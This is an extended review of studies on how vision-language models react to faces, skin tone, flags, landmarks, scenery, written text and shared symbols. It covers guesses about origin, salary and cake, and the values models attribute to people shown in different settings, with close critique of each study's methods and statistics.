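Two checks suggest caution about the direction of these differences. In one, the researchers used a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, to make a smaller set of pictures from 12 of the source photographs. They then compared whether each group's salaries came out above or below those for White people with each editor. The direction always matched between editors for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but it matched only half the time for GPT-5 and Qwen-3-VL-Plus, as expected by chance. The overall size of the differences between groups was more stable. Some sensitivity to faces therefore survives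 a change of editor, but for GPT-5 and Qwen-3-VL-Plus its direction may depend on how the editor draws the faces.

In the other check, the researchers flipped the pictures left to right. Flipping doesn't change a person's ethnicity or income, yet about 18 per cent of the answers about salary changed, as did 9 per cent of those about education. Chen and colleagues found no significant change in the differences between groups after flipping. But because flipping can change individual answers, a single changed answer after a face edit is weak evidence that the edit mattered.

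FOCUS compares edited versions of each photograph only with one another, not with the original. Familiarity with the original should therefore help a model about equally on all ten versions, so memorisation is less of a concern than it would be if edits were compared with originals.

#### Recommending a salary when there is a biography

The third task is closest to a real decision. The model acts as a hiring manager, reads a short biography with names and gendered words removed, sees a portrait, and recommends a salary. Each of the 80 portraits for an occupation appears with each of 50 biographies, which makes 24,000 cases across all occupations. The biography contains relevant evidence about the candidate, so a model could ignore the face.

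Chen and colleagues report significance tests for three models. With all occupations pooled, differences by race were clear for Llama-3.2-90B (p < 0.001), borderline for GPT-5 (p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05) and compatible with chance for Gemini-2.5-Pro (p = 0.47). Pooling can hide effects that run in opposite directions, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did show differences for cooks, nurses and teachers. For GPT-5, the difference was significant only for doctors. The averages differed most by race for chief executives, but that difference was significant only for Llama.

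GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave strongly patterned answers when they had only faces to compare, and much less consistent ones when they were given a biography and a task. If value judgements work similarly, a clear value signal, such as a father feeding his toddler, might also limit the influence of appearance. But models may use a written work history more easily than conduct shown in a picture. The biography was also not the only difference between the prompts, since only the first task included a question about stereotypes.

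### Skin tone, cakes and the colour of a shirt

In *Brown Like Chocolate*, Yongsatianchot and Sailamul (2025) generated pictures of two women side by side in a bedroom and asked models what type of cake each would be, along with questions about macarons, drinks and desserts. Each woman was Thai with very light or tan skin, European with very light skin, or African American with dark skin. Google's Imagen 4 made the pictures from scratch for the study, so no model could have memorised them, and there was no original photo for editing to distort.

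The main comparison pairs a tan-skinned Thai woman with a very light-skinned Thai woman, which varies skin tone while holding nationality constant. Most of the other pairs vary both skin tone and nationality. The study has no pair of a light-skinned Thai woman and a light-skinned European, which would isolate nationality, so its results are more informative about skin tone than about nationality.

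In the original pictures, the tan-skinned woman stood on the left in pink and her companion stood on the right in light blue, so skin tone, position and clothing varied together. To test the effects of position and clothing, the researchers swapped the women's positions and, separately, dressed both in white. They asked the questions in English and Thai. The table shows how often the tan-skinned woman received a brown or black cake, such as chocolate. Each percentage comes from 20 answers, and the averages are calculated from the two columns before them.

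| Model | Prompt | On the left | On the right | Average | Both in white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | English | 25% | 85% | 55% | 75% |
| | Thai | 30% | 75% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | English | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| | Thai | 55% | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | English | 45% | 90% | 68% | 90% |
| | Thai | 100% | 15% | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | English | 40% | 0% | 20% | 75% |
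| | Thai | 85% | 15% | 50% | 95% |

Yongsatianchot and Sailamul conclude that the association is stronger in Thai and persists when the women swap places. The first column supports the claim about Thai, but the results after the swap undermine it. Averaged over both positions, only GPT-4.1-nano gave more brown answers in Thai than in English. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 100 to 15 per cent in Thai after the swap, as we would expect if it usually named the chocolate cake first, whoever stood on the left.

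The clothing check is more informative. With both women in white, brown answers were more common than with the original pictures in six of the eight rows. The two exceptions were in Thai, where GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 100 per cent and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite fell slightly. A pink shirt probably suggests strawberry, and without it skin is the most distinctive colour. Researchers who hold clothing fixed therefore still need to choose its colour carefully, because a bright shirt can mask a response to skin tone that would appear with a white one.

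In a final check, the models were shown the tan-skinned woman alone. Brown answers fell to between 0 and 5 per cent in English, but in Thai they stayed between 60 and 90 per cent for three of the four models. This is the best evidence in the study for a real difference between the languages. However, the check did not include a light-skinned woman alone, so chocolate cake may simply be these models' usual answer in Thai.

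All four models are small versions from 2025. A cake implies nothing about attitudes to work, religion or family, and a model could match brown skin with a brown cake by colour alone, without associating the woman with any country or attitude.

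## Clothing, flags, landmarks, scenery and written language as cues to a country

A flag identifies a country exactly, and a shop sign in Thai or a view of the Taj Mahal does so almost as precisely, while a face only loosely suggests one. Researchers can also add or remove a flag without redrawing a person, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the editing.

In the experiments below, models are asked where a dish, a garment, an instrument or a photograph comes from, or which festival a picture shows. None of the experiments includes a value question, so they can't show a model inferring an opinion from a country. But they can show something close to override, where a model sees the relevant evidence, such as a plate of adobo, and still names the country that an irrelevant cue suggests.

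### ConfusedTourist: the right dish with the wrong flag

In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) collected pictures of 181 dishes, 38 traditional garments and 24 musical instruments from 57 countries. To each picture they added a flag, a landmark or both from a country other than the item's own. Their test set, ConfusedTourist, has 5,451 images, including the 243 unaltered originals.

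The team added the cues in two ways. In the first, they pasted a flag in the top right corner of the picture or a landmark in the bottom left. Neither side of the pasted image was longer than a fifth of the picture's, so it covered at most 4 per cent of the area. In the second, they used an image generator (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image) to draw a new scene around the item, as if it had been photographed in the false country. The team rated 130 of these scenes for naturalness, with an average score of 4.49 out of 5. Dishes looked the most realistic and garments the least.

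The false country was chosen either by distance or by the similarity of item descriptions. Hard pairings used the nearest country in the set or the one with the most similar item, while easy pairings used the farthest country or the one with the least similar item. Indonesian *lemper* and Japanese sushi, for example, are similar because both are rice dishes that cooks often wrap in a leaf or seaweed.

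The researchers then asked for the item's name and its country of origin. They tested 14 model settings. Eight used closed models, including GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning, and six used open models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. All the models date from 2025.

Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9. These figures must be averages over several conditions, because some individual drops are much larger. Gemini-2.5-Flash named the right country for 66.7 per cent of the original images, but for 30.3 per cent when the nearest country's flag was in the corner. Generated scenes lowered accuracy by 17.34 points on average, compared with 8.43 for pasting.

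Generated scenes lower accuracy more than pasted flags do, but pasted flags give clearer evidence because they leave the dish unchanged. A generator may redraw the dish along with the table, and the test includes no generated scenes without a false cue to show how much that matters. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, pasting in the nearest country's flag lowered accuracy from 65.4 to 34.1 per cent, while the farthest country's flag lowered it only to 63.5. If the flags were distracting the model simply as bright rectangles, both should have had a similar effect. The model seems to follow the flag mainly when the dish could plausibly come from that country.

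#### How many errors follow the false cue

*Distraction likelihood* is the share of a model's wrong answers that name the country of the added cue:

D = P(names the false country | wrong answer)

When the nearest country's flag was pasted into the pictures, the published percentages for GPT-4.1 correspond to 66 right answers and 145 wrong ones out of 211. Of the wrong answers, 133 named the flag's country, so D = 133/145 = 91.7 per cent. D was 60.0 per cent (57 of 95) with the farthest country's flag and 45.6 per cent (41 of 90) with a landmark from the nearest country.

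Some of those 133 answers might have been wrong even without a flag, since a model that can't place an Indonesian cloth may well guess Malaysia. GPT-4.1 misplaced 35 per cent of the unaltered items, which would be about 74 in a set of 211. Even if the model had already named the neighbouring country in all 74 cases, the flag would still account for about 59 of the 133 answers.

Less accurate models tended to have a higher distraction likelihood, and the correlation between accuracy and distraction likelihood was −0.76 across models and regions. Qwen3-VL was more accurate than InternVL3.5, yet its errors followed the cue more often. Distraction likelihood measures how often a model's errors follow the cue, so it can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong. Comparisons between models therefore need to include accuracy as well.

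#### GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning

Irawan and colleagues write that reasoning brought no significant benefit on either the original pictures or those altered to include false cues, but their detailed results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. The table shows how often GPT-5 named the right country. Each figure for altered pictures averages the easy and hard versions of both pairing methods.

| GPT-5 reasoning | Original | Pasted landmark | Pasted flag | Generated landmark | Generated flag |
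|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 63% | 60% | 45% | 42% | 31% |
| Low | 64% | 60% | 52% | 44% | 38% |
| High | 67% | 63% | 57% | 48% | 41% |

Pasting a flag over a twenty-fifth of the picture lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 18 points with minimal reasoning, 12 with low reasoning and still 10 with high reasoning. When the flag was the nearest country's, accuracy was 35 per cent with minimal reasoning and 50 per cent with high, a larger difference than chance would readily produce with 211 pictures. Most of the protection came from moving from minimal to low reasoning, so the paper's statement is wrong about that step, though roughly right about reasoning for longer.

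#### Attention, reasoning traces and fallback countries

Irawan and colleagues drew heatmaps of Qwen3-VL-30B's attention. For the plate of adobo with a Brazilian flag, the flag received much more attention than the food. Most of the attention to the image came from system tokens, geographic words and some common function words in the prompt. Rewording the prompt sometimes moved attention back to the object, but not consistently. The heatmaps fit the accuracy results but add only a little to them, because the team chose this model for how often its errors followed the cue, and because a high attention weight shows where information could have flowed but doesn't establish what decided the answer.

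The reasoning traces come from a sample of cases that a Gemini model got wrong. The model typically mentioned the flag first. In one case, it classified a wide-sleeved, embroidered garment as West or Central African, then chose the Democratic Republic of Congo because of the flag. It sometimes dismissed a landmark as unrelated to the object and returned to examining the object itself. When a Romanian flag appeared with Bucharest's Palace of the Parliament, it treated the two as confirming each other and stopped examining the embroidery. Because the researchers read traces only for wrong answers, these traces can't show how often the model noticed a flag and correctly ignored it.

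Some errors named neither the right country nor the false one. GPT-5 named India in 9.1 per cent of these errors, China in 6.7 per cent and Japan in 3.0 per cent. India and China were among the three most common wrong answers for every other model. Kadiyala and colleagues found the same bias towards India in photographs with no added cue. Irawan and colleagues suspect that pictures from these countries are common in the training data, perhaps because tourists take so many. GPT-5 also lost more accuracy on items from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than on those from Southeast Asia.

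### Clothing

Clothing is usually the object a model has to recognise in these tests, as in ConfusedTourist and MixCuBe. Such tests help show whether a model knows a garment, but not whether the garment misleads it about something else.

*MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) uses 279 pairs of pictures that differ in one cultural item, such as a person in Kente cloth and the same scene with a poncho. Given one caption and both pictures, GPT-4o chose the right picture 93 per cent of the time. A small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters accepted about 99 per cent of correct captions but rejected only 58 to 67 per cent of wrong ones. Such a model may agree that a garment is Ghanaian mainly because the question suggests it. The scores cover several kinds of cultural item, so they are only a rough guide to clothing.

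GeoBiaset, which inserts people into photographs of places, is the most relevant test of clothing as a distractor. Niccoli and colleagues made two versions of each person, one with instructions to use clothing typical of the person's group and one with no instructions about clothing. They conclude that the person's influence is not limited to the face. But the comparison is imprecise, because the editor may put an Indian woman in a sari without being told to. If it often does, the difference between the versions will understate the effect of clothing.

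There is little evidence on clothing as a misleading cue, even though clothes are among the first things a user would expect a model to react to. A firmer test would show a model the same woman in the same room, first in a sari and then in jeans, and ask a question to which neither outfit is relevant.

### Scenery and buildings

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of scenery, and several of its researchers also co-wrote MixCuBe. They placed 247 dishes on plain white backgrounds, then used image editors to set each dish on a table in front of a street or landmark. The 50 scenes came from five continents. Ten models had to name each dish and its country.

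When a dish was shown against a white background, the models named the right country for 26 per cent of the pictures on average. Adding a second dish made little difference (25 per cent), but adding a street or landmark in the background cut accuracy to 12 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 25 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 46 to 29 per cent.

Accuracy starts low partly because of obscure dishes and partly because of errors in the answer key, which lists karaage, a Japanese fried chicken, as Kenyan and khachapuri, a Georgian cheese bread, as Sudanese. But the key is the same in every condition, so its errors can't explain why accuracy halves.

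Editing the images could explain some of the fall. To test whether any added object would have the same effect, Kim and colleagues also tried an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear in place of the cultural distractors, and these generally affected Gemini less. This is a fair control for adding a second dish but a poor one for changing the background, because the editor then had to turn the plate to a diner's angle, add shadows and draw a table. A plain kitchen wall would have been a better comparison for the background edits.

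The direction of the errors is harder to attribute to damage. Across all models, about 15 per cent of answers changed to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12 per cent changed to a different country on the same continent. Models did best when the background came from the dish's own country. They also tended to keep their answers for dishes they recognised confidently on a white background, although the answers for some of these dishes also changed a good deal.

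Ordinary streets in the background reduced models' accuracy at naming dishes about as much as famous landmarks did. Average accuracy was 13 per cent with streets and 14 per cent with landmarks, excluding two Qwen models whose near-zero scores with landmarks look like a technical fault. Removing the Eiffel Tower from a test image but keeping a Parisian street therefore probably still leaves a cue to the country.

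*World in a Frame* and ConfusedTourist seem to conflict. Cues from another continent did the most harm in *World in a Frame*, while the most harmful flags in ConfusedTourist came from neighbouring countries. The difference may arise because scenery can fit several countries, while a flag identifies one. A Central European street is compatible with a Croatian dish, so it misleads less than a Brazilian street, which points away from Croatia. A Slovenian flag contradicts Croatia outright and also offers a believable alternative. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

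As a partial check using real photographs, Kim and colleagues collected 100 unedited pictures, each showing two dishes together. Average accuracy was 69 per cent when the dishes were cropped out and shown alone, 76 per cent when they appeared together and came from the same culture, and 61 per cent when they appeared together but came from different cultures. A neighbouring cue can therefore help or mislead even in unedited images, but this test covered only food beside other food, not scenery.

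Buildings also mislead specialised models. In an example from *HoloGeo* (2026), Geo-R1 and GeoChat, two systems for locating photographs, both wrongly answered Moldova for a picture of a medieval fortress, green Orthodox domes and a riverfront. Each feature fits much of Eastern Europe, and the combination does not identify one country. In GeoBiaset, models attended to landmarks when there were any and to the inserted person's face when there were none. If that holds more widely, removing the scenery from a picture may make a model rely more on ethnicity.

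### Writing in the picture and the language of the prompt

Written language can reach a model through a sign in the picture or through the user's question. To test the effect of signs, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made four edited versions of each of the 5,111 photographs containing readable text in *SIGNPOST-Bench*: one with selected text removed, one with other text that fits the place, one with unrelated text in a different language or script, and one with the name of a place on another continent. They then asked 20 models for the coordinates of every picture.

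The median error rose from 282 kilometres for the originals to 1,347 kilometres with the false place name. Compared with the version without the text, the average error was 379 kilometres lower with fitting text, 1,577 higher with a false place name, and 959 higher with unrelated text in another script. Editing damage is unlikely to explain the increases, since the images with fitting text went through the same editor and their error fell.

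The 959-kilometre figure matters most for value tests. That text named no particular place, yet it did about three fifths as much harm as a false address. A model seems to use the language or script itself as a clue to the country, much as it might use the Urdu calligraphy on a kitchen wall. This is often sensible, because all 20 models became less accurate without the native text. It is a mistake only when other evidence is better or when the question isn't about location.

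Among pictures whose false place the researchers could find on a map, 6.5 per cent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers and 20.1 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's were within 50 kilometres of that place. Larger models were not always more resistant, as the figure was 16.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B but 9.6 per cent for the 30B version. On average, every model's answers moved towards the false place, but only 44.5 to 60.6 per cent of individual answers did, depending on the model, so a minority of very large shifts produced much of the effect.

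Asking for coordinates is unusual, so Li and colleagues also had two models name the country. Gemini-2.5-Flash named the country suggested by the false text in 38 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 57 per cent, even though the prompt told them to first write down what the scene and the text each suggested. Two models are too few to establish a general rate, but the result supports Wang and colleagues' decision to keep readable text out of their drawings.

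There is less evidence about the language of the prompt. Irawan and colleagues cite work by Ye and co-authors in which models' understanding of images differed greatly between languages. Answers in the cake experiment also differed between Thai and English. Neither result concerns a country's values, and a weaker grasp of Thai could explain the difference in the cake experiment without any cultural association.

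A good test would also need to separate the language from the country it suggests. *Whose Values Are Generated?* does this for image generators. It keeps each scenario the same in English, Chinese, Thai and Hindi, and names no country, one that matches the language (Thailand for a Thai prompt) or one that doesn't (the United States). If Thai changes the result even when the prompt names the United States, the named country can't be the reason. The translators are not allowed to adapt the scenario to local customs, because that could add the values being tested. The same design would work for a model that chooses between two drawings.

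### Symbols that several cultures share

Some cues appear in many countries. A picture of a large fire at night may show a Scottish festival, an Iranian one or a burning warehouse. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 77 pictures of fire, of which 30 showed Western festivals, 37 showed non-Western festivals and 10 showed emergencies. Each model was asked to identify the cultural event or tradition, which is a misleading question when the picture shows a wildfire.

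The models recognised Burning Man, the American desert festival, in 60 to 100 per cent of its pictures. No model recognised Huobajie, the torch festival of China's Yi people, in any picture, and the best score for Sadeh, an Iranian festival, was 14 per cent. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was uncertain, it tended to answer Burning Man or Guy Fawkes Night.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to Western bias, and their explanation is partly convincing. But the models did almost as badly on Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, where the best score was 10 per cent. Fame on the internet may matter more than being Western. (The paper also includes a case study in which GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie, which conflicts with the zero in its own results.)

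The pictures of emergencies worried the researchers most, because several models mistook a fire for a celebration. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worst, with three errors in ten pictures, and three models made none. The test shows that models can make this mistake, but with so few pictures and a question that presupposed a festival, it gives little idea of how often they would make it if a user simply asked what was going on.

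A symbol shared by several cultures can make a value test misleading even when the designer has removed every flag and sign. Suppose a question about the importance of religion comes with a drawing of villagers around a bonfire. The bonfire may be part of a sacred festival, such as Inti Raymi in Peru, or just part of a party. If a model mistakes Inti Raymi for Guy Fawkes Night, it will miss the religious meaning, and its error will look like a lack of information about Peruvian values even though the model only misidentified the festival.

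## Values attributed to the same person in different settings

In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser directly tested which values models attribute to people, rather than whether models can name the country a dish comes from. They showed models the same person in different surroundings, such as a church and a mosque, and asked each time what moral, ethical or political values the person held.

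The pictures contain few value signals. A church is some evidence of how much religion matters to the person standing in it, as a headscarf can be, but an expensive living room is almost no evidence of respect for authority. The study can therefore test recognition and recall, but not override.

### One person in several settings

Most of the experiments on ethnicity kept the scene and changed the person. Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* instead keeps the person and changes the scene. An image generator drew 7,200 people from 144 descriptions that combined race, age and gender. The settings came from real photographs, with nobody in them, of places of worship of six religions, scenes from eight countries, and homes at three income levels. An image editor then placed a person in every setting of one kind. A set about religion, for example, has six pictures of the same person, in a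 church, a mosque, a synagogue, a Hindu temple, a Buddhist temple and a Shinto shrine.

Software rejected a picture if the person or the background had changed too much. It then cut the person out again, and a large Qwen2.5-VL model had to recognise the setting from what was left. Rejected pictures went back to the editor for up to 25 more attempts, with a new background if necessary. The team also reviewed random samples by eye. This process produced 59,827 images in 10,331 sets, about half of them on religion.

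Because of this filter, the test contains only backgrounds that a Qwen model could recognise. That may have helped the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which recognised the religious setting in 86 per cent of pictures and the country in 84 per cent, more than any of the other five main models.

For a religious setting, one question was "Based on the depicted religious context, what moral values does this person hold?" The model had to reply with a comma-separated list of values. Other versions asked about the national or socioeconomic context, and about ethical or political values. Each model answered each question three times.

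The six main models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.6-27B, Molmo-7B, Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-v1.6. All are open models of modest size, and only Qwen3.6-27B dates from 2026. These six and three other sizes of InternVL3 produced 4.8 million responses in total.

Because the question tells the model to go by the setting, different answers for the church and the mosque are not errors in themselves.

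### From lists of words to a comparison with surveys

To compare millions of lists, Howard and colleagues sorted the values using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns. They used the version with six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Authority, for example, covers deference, order and hierarchy, and sanctity covers purity and religious devotion. GPT-5.4 assigned every distinct value to one of these or to none. If a response lists eight values and two belong to authority, its authority share is 0.25. The researchers averaged these shares over all responses for each setting.

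This sorting is fairly rough. The three researchers sorted 50 values by hand without seeing GPT-5.4's labels, and they agreed only moderately (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding GPT-5.4 as a fourth rater gave 0.49, so the model was about as reliable as a person at a task on which people often disagree. Averaging over thousands of responses removes most random errors, but not errors that are more common in one setting than another.

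The reference figures came from two surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), which was written to measure the theory's concepts, covered 5,312 respondents in 22 countries. The World Values Survey was not, so three language models sorted 239 of its questions by foundation, and the researchers kept the 88 on which at least two models agreed. They then checked whether the surveys gave similar results in the 15 countries in both. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.89 for authority, loyalty and sanctity, but negative for care and the two halves of fairness, so the researchers left those three out of the comparison. The statements about working mothers and male political leaders fell under fairness, so they are not in the results below.

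Shares of a list and scores on a questionnaire have different units, so the study compares only their order. For each pair of settings, it checks whether the same setting ranks higher in both the model's output and the survey. The expected proportion of matching pairs is 0.50 by chance. The study also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed.

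By these measures, agreement with the surveys was patchy. Qwen3.6-27B had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the MFQ-2 across five countries, but the other models ranged from −0.10 to 0.43. On religion, the best model reached 0.41 and the worst −0.18. LLaVA-v1.6 matched the World Values Survey best across countries, with 0.50, but it picked the right country for only 23 per cent of the pictures. Its match with the survey may well be due to chance, because there were only six countries to rank.

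### Jaccard sensitivity and the noise floor

A simpler way to measure the influence of a setting is to count how many of the listed values change. Suppose a model attributes faith, honesty and kindness to a woman in a church, faith, honesty and modesty to her in a mosque, and faith, peace and kindness to her in a Buddhist temple. The *Jaccard similarity* of two lists, A and B, is the number of values they share divided by the number of different values in the two together:

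J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The church list shares two of four values with the mosque list and two of four with the temple list, so J = 0.5 for both pairs. The mosque and temple lists share only faith, one of five values, so J = 0.2. The average is 0.4, and the *sensitivity* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Sensitivity ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The measure doesn't account for meaning, so "kindness" and "compassion" count as no more alike than "kindness" and "obedience".

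Now suppose the model is given the church picture three times and outputs faith, honesty and kindness, then faith, honesty and charity, then faith, love and kindness. The same calculation again gives 0.6, although the picture has not changed. This score is the *noise floor*, and only sensitivity above it can be due to the setting. The table shows each model's sensitivity and noise floor, averaged over all kinds of setting and value.

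| Model | Same picture (noise floor) | Different settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

(Howard and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.)

For LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo-7B, at least 98 per cent of the apparent sensitivity was ordinary variation. LLaVA-v1.6 is among the models least responsive to culture, although the figures for different settings alone make it look like the most responsive.

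The ranking at the top of the table is less certain because the models ran at different temperatures, which control how much chance affects the choice of each token. Qwen2.5-VL ran at almost zero, while the others ran at 0.7 or 1.0. Its low noise floor is largely a result of that setting, which made it give nearly the same list every time it was given the same picture.

Repeating the same picture is also a lenient control. Even at zero temperature, different lighting or a different camera angle may alter a model's list, much as flipping a portrait changed some of the salary guesses in tests by Chen and colleagues. Comparing photographs of two different churches would give a stricter noise floor, since it would include this variation too.

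The wording of the question also affects sensitivity. Howard and colleagues removed its opening phrase about the depicted context and tested the models on a smaller sample. Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity for ethical values in religious settings fell from 0.60 to 0.23, while Gemma-3's fell only from 0.69 to 0.60. These figures pool the three answers to each picture, so they are not directly comparable with the table. Much of Qwen2.5-VL's response to religious buildings apparently depended on the instruction to consider them.

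### Income and respect for authority

Howard and colleagues found three patterns in which models departed from the surveys. In the first, which appeared in all six models, the models attribute more authority values to people in richer homes, whereas they report that poorer people endorse authority more than richer people do in the World Values Survey. The rank correlations ranged from −0.33 for Molmo-7B to −0.83 for LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen3.6-27B. They stayed negative for every model when the researchers counted only values that three other language models had all assigned to the same foundation.

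The underlying figures make this look less like a reversal. The table shows the survey's authority score at each income level and the authority share in the lists from five of the models. A higher (less negative) score means more support for authority.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
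| InternVL3-8B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Poor and rich respondents have the same score to two decimal places. A measure based only on order ignores how small the difference is, so a model can be marked wrong for misordering two groups that are practically equal. The more secure finding is that several models produce a difference where the survey has almost none. Qwen2.5-VL's authority share, for example, doubles between a poor home and a middle-income one.

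The survey scores are so close that small decisions about the questionnaire could change their order. Three of the 17 authority questions ask whether a government should have the right to watch people in public, monitor their emails, or collect information about them without their knowledge. The study counts support for the first two as support for authority but support for the third as opposition to it, which looks like a mistake.

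"Low income" also means different things in the survey and in the pictures. Survey respondents report where their household stands within their own country, so a German who feels poor counts as low-income. The pictures come from Dollar Street, which covers homes in 63 countries, and a low-income home there is probably poor by world standards. Poor and rich homes may also look as if they are in different parts of the world, so the model could be reacting to the region instead of the income.

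An example from Gemma-3 raises a further doubt. In a poor home, the model credited a young White man with compassion, altruism, solidarity and humanitarianism, among other values. In a rich home, the same man's values included ambition, tradition, respect and discretion. The first list would suit an aid worker better than someone who lives there. If the model took him for a visitor, comparing its answer with what poor people say about themselves makes little sense. (The second list also shows how rough the sorting is, since GPT-5.4 counted "discretion" as an authority value.)

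Some of the differences resemble a familiar stereotype of poor people as warm and rich people as competent. Howard and colleagues matched the values to a dictionary of words for these traits. Among the ethical values that Qwen3.6-27B listed and that appeared in the dictionary, the share suggesting warmth fell from 71 per cent when the person was shown in a poor home to 43 per cent in a rich one, while the share suggesting competence rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

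The models got some of the income differences right. The survey's sanctity scores fall clearly as income rises, from −1.34 to −1.49 to −1.68. All six models had a positive correlation with that order, and three reached 0.83.

### Middle Eastern people in rich, poor and American settings

The other two patterns depend on who is in the picture. The table shows agreement with the surveys for people the dataset labels Middle Eastern, alongside the range for the other five groups (Black, East Asian, Latino, South Asian and White). The income columns use the World Values Survey, and the American columns use the MFQ-2.

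| Model | Income: Middle Eastern | Income: other groups | US setting: Middle Eastern | US setting: other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.11 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.19 | 0.52–0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81–0.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.33 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36–0.78 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.37 | 0.44–0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.56 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |
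| Molmo-7B | 0.70 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72–0.86 |

Across income settings, four models scored below chance for Middle Eastern people. Gemma-3 scored 0.19 for them (5 of 27 comparisons ordered correctly) and 0.85 for Black people (23 of 27). Each score covers every combination of three pairs of income levels, three foundations and three kinds of value.

Howard and colleagues suggest that the models give Middle Eastern people much the same values, centred on faith, family and deference, whatever home they are in. Gemma-3's lists for one elderly woman fit this description, with tradition, humility or wisdom, and some form of respect at all three income levels. But a model that ignored income would order the settings at random and score about 0.50. A score of 0.19 requires a model to reverse the survey's order fairly consistently, so the similarity of the values across settings cannot fully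 explain it.

The survey reference is also limited because the researchers use one worldwide average per income level for every racial group. If income is linked to different attitudes in Egypt or Iran than in the world as a whole, a model that reflected this would score lower for Middle Eastern people.

The American pattern is easier to interpret because, of the five countries that the study could match to the MFQ-2, the United States has the lowest averages on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Attributing fewer such values in American settings than elsewhere is therefore consistent with the survey. Three models did this less reliably for Middle Eastern people. In one example, Gemma-3 was shown young men in American settings. Its list for the White man included ambition, optimism and patriotism, and its list for the Black man included ambition, resilience and diversity. Its list for the Middle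 Eastern man included respect, hospitality, tradition, family, honour, modesty, faith and piety. The question was about the national context, but the man's appearance seems to have affected the answer more than the American background did.

Poor picture quality is an unlikely cause of these patterns, since the editor preserved Middle Eastern people slightly better than any other group, according to an automatic similarity measure. Clothing is harder to rule out. Each person wears the same clothes across settings, but the generated people differ between groups and may be dressed differently. A headscarf or a beard could then produce part of the apparent effect of race. Editing only the face, as Chen and colleagues did, would separate the effect of race from that of clothing.

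The patterns also depend on the wording. Without the phrase about the depicted context, Gemma-3's scores for Middle Eastern people at the three income levels were still low, at 0.11–0.33, but Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 0.06–0.33 to 0.39–0.50 on the same sample. The national pattern nearly disappeared. Across the five countries, the average shortfall for Middle Eastern people shrank from 0.17 to 0.05 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.09 to 0.01 for Gemma-3.

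For the other groups, race made little difference to how well the models agreed with the surveys. In religious settings, the models did about equally well whether or not the person fitted a stereotype, such as a South Asian person in a Hindu temple. They seem to have based their answers mostly on the building, as the question asked.

### Naming the setting instead of showing it

In a text-only test, Howard and colleagues replaced each picture with a sentence such as "You are looking at a picture of a person in a Christian church" and asked the same questions. The table shows each model's average rank correlation with the survey, first with the picture and then with the sentence, for the four models with published results.

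| Comparison | Gemma-3 | LLaVA-v1.6 | Molmo-7B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, MFQ-2 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.06 | −0.07 / 0.17 |
| Nationality, World Values Survey | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.06 | −0.03 / 0.06 |
| Religion, World Values Survey | −0.18 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.04 |
| Income, World Values Survey | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.06 / −0.16 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.33 / −0.02 |

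Howard and colleagues conclude that the effect of nationality depends mostly on the country's name, while the effects of religion and income depend strongly on the image. The income results support this, since all four models did better with pictures. The conclusion about religion rests on Qwen2.5-VL alone, because the other three models agreed little with the reference data even with pictures. For nationality, three models did better with the name when compared with the MFQ-2, but two did much better with the picture when compared with the World Values Survey.

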